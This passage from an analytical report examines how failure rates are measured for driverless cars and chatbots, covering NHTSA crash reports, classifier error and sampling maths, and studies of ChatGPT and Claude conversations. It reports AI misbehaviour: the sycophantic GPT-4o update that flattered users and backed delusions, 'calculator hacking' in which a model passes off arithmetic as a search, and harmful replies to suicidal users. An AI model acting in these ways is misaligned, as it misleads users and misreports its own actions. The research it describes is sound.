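An incomplete crash report can barely affect the crash rate yet hide a serious defect. Suppose a company reports that its car struck a pedestrian but leaves out that the car then moved on with the person underneath. The crash rate per million miles stays the same because the crash is still counted. But a reader would think another driver had caused the collision and miss the important defect, which was in what the software did after the impact. NHTSA uses these reports to decide what to investigate, so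 the omission could matter more than a hundred minor crashes.

Omissions are common in the reports, though most are probably less serious. Companies fill in fixed fields, such as whether an airbag deployed, and also write a description. Jang used a language model to classify, from the description alone, whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. In 18% of the crashes where an airbag deployed, the model classified the crash as not serious enough and the description didn't mention the airbag. The wording also affected which car the model identified as the striking one. The damage showed that the automated car hit the other car in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these.

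Teoh and colleagues used the airbag field directly, so that omission does not affect their count. Their other judgements relied on descriptions that companies wrote and often partly redacted. NHTSA compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, but in May 2026 it declined to require independent verification because this would delay the first warning. Speed does matter, but NHTSA could still audit a random sample of the reports afterwards.

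### Failures without a crash

A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may cause serious harm without crashing. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency had documented cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

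These events have to appear in the crash reports only if a collision follows. Waymo says its analysis includes crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. But if a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits someone else, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison because nothing touched its car. This matches how police records count vehicles, but it means the rates don't measure how much danger a badly placed car creates for others.

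A rate for these failures would need its own case definition and measure of exposure. Encounters with emergency vehicles would be a better measure than miles, because a car might drive thousands of miles without meeting an ambulance. Waymo's cars film their surroundings constantly, so the company could probably count these encounters, but its published exposure data contain only miles.

### The school-bus recall

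American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but in 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one where a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, so the violations would not have appeared in its crash rates.

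As with medical devices, a software update can count as a recall. A vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix it, and the agency tracks the fix as a recall whether a mechanic replaces a part or the company sends new software over the internet. Waymo can update its whole fleet remotely, so it may finish a repair before filing the recall. It completed the school-bus update on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

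The recall covered all of the more than 3,000 cars with the affected system. A recall of a conventional car is complete when the new part is in place, but completing a software recall shows only that every car has the new version. Someone still has to check that the cars behave differently. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

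That doesn't necessarily mean the update had no effect. Suppose NHTSA knew of 10 incidents in the three school months before an update and 15 in the seven school months after it. Most of the incidents (60%) would have come after the update, but the monthly number would have fallen from 3.3 to 2.1. If the fleet's monthly mileage had also doubled, incidents per mile would have fallen by about two-thirds. NHTSA has not published the total or the number in each period, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

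The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it. Counts of bus encounters and violations before and after the update would show much better how well it worked.

Waymo later recalled thousands of cars for a different fault. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. The company suspended freeway trips. Its published crash rates exclude freeways, so they could not have revealed this fault either.

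### Mileage and tests in the 2026 rulemaking

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and place, with separate figures for cars with and without a driver. They also ask for one main record per crash, standard codes for damage, and the injury scale that police use. Such a database would have made much of their work unnecessary, and they doubt that anyone can keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.

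When NHTSA sought to renew its authority to collect the crash reports in May 2026, it considered requiring companies to report mileage but decided against it. It described the reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden on companies. The agency can still ask for mileage during an investigation. It also declined to require reports of near-misses.

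The reasoning fits the order's original purpose, but reporting mileage seems unlikely to add much work. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated driving systems and estimates that each crash report takes two hours. If a monthly mileage report took as long, the companies would spend about 1,600 hours a year on it, adding 8% to the 19,208 hours NHTSA already estimates for the whole order. Mileage would also help with early warning, because ten similar crashes are more alarming in a fleet that has driven 1 million miles than in one that has driven 100 million.

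NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give supporters of mileage reporting another chance to argue for it. It is also working on separate safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure performance. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends.

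A test of this kind could cover encounters with school buses and ambulances, which crash rates miss. It would also let a regulator check new software before it had driven far enough to produce a useful rate. But by the rule of three, a car that passes 100 staged encounters with a school bus could still fail in up to about 3% of similar encounters, and real streets vary more than a test track. NHTSA would still need a count of encounters and violations on the road to find out whether cars that pass the test also stop for real buses.

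## Chatbot failures counted from the developer's own logs

A company that runs a chatbot has a record of every conversation, so it knows the exposure exactly. Failures are harder to count. Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so developers use software to find failures, and when failures are rare, the software's false alarms can outnumber them. OpenAI has published how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, but not how often ChatGPT answers them badly. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates for some other failures, but outsiders can't check those rates against the conversations.

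### Signs of suicidal intent among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It makes the same kind of estimate for two other risks.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
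| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person may show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal intent each week, that would be about 1.35 million people. This figure measures exposure, the number of people to whom ChatGPT could give a harmful reply about suicide, rather than failures. A comparable figure for a driverless car would be the number of times it encountered a school bus.

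### How often ChatGPT replied badly

OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT in three ways, using guides that describe desired and undesired replies. Software graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each topic. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 and older models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how much the share of undesired replies had fallen in real conversations.

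| Undesired replies | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test, August to October version of GPT-5 | 23% to 9% (61% fewer) | 73% to 8% (89% fewer) | 50% to 3% (94% fewer) |
| Clinicians' ratings, GPT-4o to October version of GPT-5 | 52% fewer | 39% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Real conversations, August to October version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |

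These figures don't give the share of bad replies in ordinary conversations with suicidal users. For real conversations, OpenAI reports only a 65% reduction, which could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The automated test gives absolute shares, but OpenAI chose its conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies. Applying the test's 9% to 1.35 million people would suggest that about 120,000 get a bad reply each week. If the real share were 1%, the number would be 13,500. Mengesha and colleagues had to apply test results to ordinary conversations in this way for their national trend estimate.

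Choosing hard cases can also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Suppose an old and a new version each reply badly in 10 of 100 conversations, but in different ones. On a test made of the 10 conversations where the old version failed, the old version would score 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally safe. This may be why the reductions for psychosis and emotional reliance are larger in the automated test than in real conversations.

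Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well OpenAI's hard tests predict changes in real failure rates. For failures whose real rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions of GPT-5, the hard tests predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers' own method takes real conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. It predicted the right direction 92% of the time for the same kinds of failure. The researchers work for OpenAI and were recommending their own method, but the company had no obvious interest in showing that its standard tests predict badly.

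Expert judgement adds further uncertainty. OpenAI reports that the clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. Suppose every reply has one correct label and each clinician independently mislabels a share e of replies. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e², so agreement of 71% to 77% implies that e is between 13% and 18%. Errors this frequent would greatly inflate a low failure rate. For example, if 2% of ordinary replies were bad, a clinician who mislabelled 15% of replies would call about 16% of them bad. The error may be smaller in practice, because clinicians probably agree more often about ordinary replies than about hard ones, and having several clinicians rate each reply would reduce it.

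OpenAI's later updates do not give the missing rate. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. These cases were again deliberately difficult, and the page does not give the original rate of safe responses or a new estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent.

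### Classifier errors when cases are rare

To find the 0.15%, a developer runs a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into those that show a sign of risk and those that don't. Its sensitivity is the share of risky conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. The share it flags in total, called the apparent prevalence, is

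**apparent prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)**

This has the same form as the reporting identity for medical devices, with sensitivity in place of the reporting fraction. The last term consists of false alarms.

Suppose that 1,500 of 1 million conversations (0.15%) show suicidal intent and that the classifier has 90% sensitivity. It flags 1,350 of those 1,500. The other 998,500 conversations don't show suicidal intent, but there are so many that even a very small error rate produces a lot of false alarms.

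| Specificity | Risky conversations flagged | False alarms | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,350 | About 1,000 | 0.23% |
| 99.5% | 1,350 | About 5,000 | 0.63% |

A specificity of 99.5% sounds excellent, yet the classifier reports more than four times the true prevalence. Rearranging the equation gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which recovers the true figure:

**true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

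In the second row, the unrounded apparent prevalence is 0.634%, and (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) is 0.0015, or 0.15%.

The correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 0.235% of conversations, which implies a true prevalence of 0.15%. A developer who believed the specificity was 99.8% would calculate a prevalence of 0.04%. Using the correct specificity but assuming a sensitivity of 80% would change the result much less, to 0.17%.

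False alarms can also hide a trend. If the true prevalence in this example halved while the number of false alarms stayed constant, the share of flagged conversations would fall by only 29%, from 0.235% to 0.167%. A constant reporting fraction doesn't distort the trend in this way, because it cancels out when an analyst compares two periods.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But on its page, OpenAI does not give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity or a confidence interval, or say whether it corrected the 0.15% for false alarms. If it did not, and the specificity was 99.9%, the true share would be about 0.06%.

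The estimate could also be too low. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes cases in which the classifier that blocks harmful content underestimated how severe the content was. If the software that counts suicidal users has the same weakness, it will miss some of them.

### How many conversations someone has to read

A developer could avoid classifier errors by having people read a random sample of conversations. To estimate a share p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, they would need to read about

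**n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (r² × p)**

conversations. For a prevalence of 0.15% and a margin of a tenth of that value, n is about 256,000. The sample has to be this large because only about 384 of those conversations would be risky, and the precision depends on that number. At two minutes per conversation, the reading would take one person nearly five years, and the formula assumes that every label is correct.

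Measuring the classifier's specificity directly would be no easier. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 conversations known to be harmless.

Two-phase sampling reduces the work. As in the audit of a hospital AI registry, people read random samples from two groups, the conversations the classifier flagged and those it did not. The table shows an invented example with 10 million conversations, a true prevalence of 0.15%, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity.

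| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 63,425 | 9,936,575 |
| Read by people | 6,500 | 31,000 |
| Found to be risky | 1,384 | 5 |
| Estimated number of risky conversations | About 13,500 | About 1,600 |

The estimated total is about 15,100 failures, or 0.15% of conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.14% to 0.17%. Reading 37,500 conversations gives nearly the same precision as reading 256,000 chosen at random. The developer doesn't need to know the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, because the readers find its mistakes in both groups.

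Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the five risky conversations in the unflagged sample, each of which represents about 320 conversations (9,936,575 ÷ 31,000). The classifier should therefore flag too much rather than too little, because people reviewing flagged conversations can easily discard false alarms, while missed cases are scattered among millions of harmless conversations. A developer who skipped the unflagged sample would get 0.135%, a tenth too low.

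While reading the flagged conversations, reviewers could also judge ChatGPT's replies in the 1,384 that turned out to be risky, which would supply the rate that OpenAI has not published. If 5% of those conversations contained a bad reply, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 6%. The result would not cover the risky conversations that the classifier missed, where ChatGPT's replies may well be worse because ChatGPT may miss the same warning signs.

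### Two studies that measured failures in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). One failure they looked for was "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. It counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

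Opus classified 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million, as having severe reality distortion potential. The team also counted conversations with signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), the user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that did not fit their own values. Typically, they had sent a message Claude had written and later regretted it.

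These rates measure a defined failure with a known exposure, unlike OpenAI's figures on suicide. But the intervals account only for chance. In the team's test, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If it also dropped a tenth of those in which a user had adopted a false belief, the true rate would be 0.053%, just outside the published interval.

False alarms could matter more. In tests against human labels, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, but that does not show how often it rated a harmless conversation as severe. If it did so once in 2,000 conversations, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actual harm as a likely lower bound because many users never return to describe what happened. Missing those cases lowers the estimate, but false alarms raise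 it. The paper warns against treating its rates as precise.

The rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms studied, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for relationship conversations stayed the same.

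Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information, in 35.2 of every 100,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. It was one of 20 kinds of failure they tracked in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, using a language model to judge the last reply in each. Here too, the result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 harmless replies, about 30 of the 35 would be false alarms.

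The forecast before release was 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low, mostly because the simulation did not reproduce the real system closely enough. Across all 20 types of failure, the method was no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better for failures whose rates changed substantially. Developers can therefore use a simulation to detect a change before release, but it doesn't replace counting failures afterwards.

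### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The withdrawal is the closest a chatbot has come to a recall, although no regulator classified the fault. The newer reporting duties in the EU and California cover only certain serious incidents.

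OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not prevent the problem. The automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of users' positive reactions.

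A larger trial would not have helped, because flattery can raise the ratings that the trial measured. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Sharma and colleagues later found the same pattern in ratings of Claude. Conversations with at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users acted on Claude's advice and regretted it got a below-average share. User ratings can therefore reveal failures that people recognise, but flattery and delusions may raise ratings instead of lowering them.

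The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage data, internal signals and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT had supported delusions and destructive ideas. Complaints exposed the problem quickly because the change was sudden and affected a product with 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The slow increase in vascular complications with the Mynx artery-closure device produced no comparable outcry.

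In its explanation, OpenAI didn't report how many sycophantic replies the chatbot gave before, during or after the update, how many people received one, or how many acted on it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the update doubled the rate of sycophancy or multiplied it by ten. The company could have measured the change with little effort, because a common failure needs a much smaller sample than a rare one. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% of conversations, reviewers would need to read about 430 conversations from before the update and 430 from after it.

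OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over problems that it can't measure perfectly. These changes should catch another sycophantic update, but they're less likely to catch a problem that nobody has thought to test for. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI did not yet track it. To find failures that users never report, OpenAI has also had language models search past conversations for users who became more upset as they talked, then consider whether ChatGPT's replies were the reason. Some of those users will have been upset for other reasons, so the method finds cases to investigate but doesn't produce a failure rate.

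### Conversations and harms missing from the logs

A developer's logs are complete, but privacy rules limit how researchers can use them. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone who wants to discuss suicide or an illegal plan may be more likely to choose a temporary chat, so the rates for sensitive topics could be too low.

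Limits on how long a company keeps conversations make trends harder to measure. To measure changes over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. In a sample of more than 500,000, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have become worse, users may have started to tell it more about their problems, or the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

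Privacy also restricted the study to single conversations. If a user asked Claude for advice, acted on it and described the result in a new conversation, the study would treat the two conversations as unrelated. A user who never mentioned the result would not appear among the cases of actual harm.

The most serious harms happen after the conversation ends. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend, and later died. A log can contain every message but not the death, and it can't show whether a different reply would have changed anything. To estimate how often conversations like this precede a death, researchers would need to link chat records to death records, as the Australian hip registry links its patients to the national death index.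 They would also need a comparison group, because people in distress may be more likely both to confide in a chatbot and to die by suicide.

That kind of link would be far more intrusive for chatbot users than for patients with hip implants. Patients expect a hospital to know their names, whereas many people confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody else will find out. Asking users for permission to link their records might be more acceptable, though the people at greatest risk might be the least likely to agree.

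### What outsiders can check

OpenAI chooses the case definitions, runs the classifiers, and decides which results to publish and when. Nobody outside the company can draw a random sample of conversations and relabel it. OpenAI also warns that its methods will change and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Exposure is less of a problem, since the company has usage data and publishes some of it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for example, presents combined data on how people use personal accounts.

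Outsiders can roughly estimate these failure rates from public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this with WildChat, a set of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the resulting failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The estimates for three recent models were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates.

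Estimates with an error of that size can still distinguish a failure that occurs once in 100 conversations from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they can't show whether a new version is twice as safe as the old one. The errors were also much larger for failures linked to tools and longer tasks, which are rare in the older conversations. The researchers could check the estimates only because they worked at OpenAI and had access to the real rates. Anyone who applied the method to another company's chatbot would have to assume it works equally well there.

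Outside testers can also pose as users. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, run by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested it. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and that no alerts arrived.

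OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The only accounts that received alerts had weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

If the 13 new accounts were independent trials, the absence of any alerts would rule out an alert rate above about 21%, with 95% confidence. But a delay in activation would have affected many accounts at once, so they may count as far fewer than 13 trials. The result is a serious warning about new accounts, but it can't be used to estimate how often alerts fail for families who have used the feature for months.

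In its first report on teenage users, published on the same day as the test results, OpenAI said they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, which is a measure of exposure. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists what the institute considers missing, including the number of linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI could estimate how often alerts are missed by having clinicians read random samples of teenagers' conversations that did and did not trigger an alert. An outside auditor could repeat the reading under a confidentiality agreement.

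## Trends estimated from public AI incident databases

Outsiders can't read a developer's logs, but two public databases collect news reports of harm involving AI. They are the volunteer-supported AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Neither records how much people use AI, so their counts can't give a failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating trends instead, by combining the databases with other public data. Their main result, that chatbots became safer in conversations about self-harm, depends much more on one company's test scores than on the databases.

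### How the two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles but also court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Editors check that each report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving AI and group reports of the same event under one number. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions (84%), so the interests of a fairly small group affect what the database contains.

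*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by one of the database's editors, reports that the database's incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The database added 148 incidents from May to July, 37% more than the 108 Atherton had reported for November to January. But about 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had searched the local press there for earlier cases. Without them, the increase is 23%. Some of the other incidents were also old, including an alleged wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

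*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD automatically compiles its database. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 daily events that involve AI into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated news. They also classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

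In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of about 23 a day. Many of these are hazards, which involve no harm. Mengesha and colleagues found that 5,312 of 14,530 entries (37%) were hazards. Recent hazards include a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

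The monitor also counts some events more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event is likely to become a new entry. Duplicates can also appear on the same day, as with two entries dated 12 September 2026 that both describe the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI calling for slower AI development.

The OECD presents its AI incident monitor as a record of media coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the total. Tracking shares suits data drawn from media coverage, but a theme's share can fall while the related harm grows, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

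### Which harms reach the databases

An incident has to pass six steps before it appears in a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining incidents passed each step, 1.6% of all incidents (0.5⁶) would reach the database. If 60% passed each step, 4.7% would, so the count would triple without any change in the amount of harm.

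Public incident databases are most likely to capture sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring program that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody may ever notice that pattern or report it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes a similar point about emotional dependence on chatbots, which develops slowly and rarely produces an event that a journalist could report.

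Companies seldom fill the gaps in public incident databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' mandatory filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The databases cover few incidents even when another authority has records of them. For example, one new entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a patient's stroke after surgery with the TruDi navigation system, and the FDA had received at least 100 reports about that system.

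The reporting bias probably changes over time, so it would not cancel out of a trend as a constant bias would. Atherton told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, much as news coverage can prompt more reports about a medicine. But a mistake that made headlines in 2023 may be too ordinary to report in 2026, which would lower the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes both effects and suggests that growing underreporting is probably much the larger. If so, the databases would increasingly understate the growth in harm.

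### From a count to a trend

Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question, because a question like "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?" could mean many things. Each question specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe (SORT). For wrongful arrests, the subject is people arrested by state or local police in the United States, the opportunity is an arrest based on a facial recognition lead, the risk event is a wrongful arrest due to misidentification, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

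The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Source of the estimate | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, such as crash reports to a regulator |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | For example, surveys, user numbers and company statements |
| 3 | A range given by experts | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
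| 4 | None | The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

At tier 2, incident databases give a lower bound on harm, on the reasoning that at least as much harm occurred as people recorded. The trends in exposure and the failure rate together determine the class.

| | Failure rate falling | Failure rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
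| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

A case is "unclassifiable" if the analyst can't establish one of the trends or if one is almost flat. The labels describe only a direction. Total harm may still be growing in a "mitigating" case, because exposure can rise faster than the failure rate falls.

### The chatbot self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which American users talk to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared 2024 with 2025 on the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

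They first used a language model to search the AI Incident Database. It found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025, to which it assigned between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Of those 12, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite reports covering many people. Two of the composite reports account for almost the whole increase. One was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other was about OpenAI's statement on how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's figure measures exposure rather than harm, so the 2025 total is not a safe lower bound on harm.

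The researchers found one case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD monitor after removing composite reports and duplicates. Before that, the monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent tenfold rise.

Since these counts were far too small to represent all conversations, the main estimate uses other data. In effect it multiplies four numbers:

**conversations with a bad reply = weekly US users × 0.15% × number of weeks × share of replies that are bad**

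The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal intent. The researchers estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests of its default models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
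| Of these, with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

Exposure rose and the failure rate fell, so the case is "mitigating". To express their uncertainty, the researchers assumed each harm estimate was probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

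On the paper's assumptions, the probability that chatbots became safer is above 80%, which is higher than the 58.6% score for mitigating. The failure rate falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by that much in 14%. The method assigns only the difference between these shares, about 69%, to the four named classes, and the rest to unclassifiable. Splitting the 69% in the ratio 82 to 14 gives about 59% for mitigating and 10% for escalating. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, though it is based on error ranges that the researchers describe as rough estimates.

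### One company's figures on both sides

In this case the exposure estimate is the first three terms of the formula for harm, so dividing harm by exposure cancels them and leaves only the share of bad replies. The falling failure rate therefore restates OpenAI's test scores, in which the share of bad replies fell from about 60% to 20% in August 2025 and 8% in October. Similarly, the rise in exposure restates the growth in users, because the 0.15% comes from a single estimate in October 2025 and the paper applies it to both years.

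The test conversations were deliberately difficult. If every version of ChatGPT gives bad replies a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are ten times too high, but the trend is still correct. The trend would be wrong if the tests exaggerated the improvement, and there is some reason to think they did. Bad replies fell from 60% to 8% in the tests, a reduction of 87%, whereas the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI found a reduction of 52%.

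If the reduction was 52% from August onwards and the number of users grew steadily during the year, the failure rate for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. With the same error ranges, the method would give "unclassifiable" a weight of 56% and "mitigating" a weight of 33%. However, OpenAI reported 65% fewer bad replies in real conversations after the October update, which is close to the 60% reduction that the paper uses for the same period. Data from actual use therefore support that part of the trend, though they again come from OpenAI.

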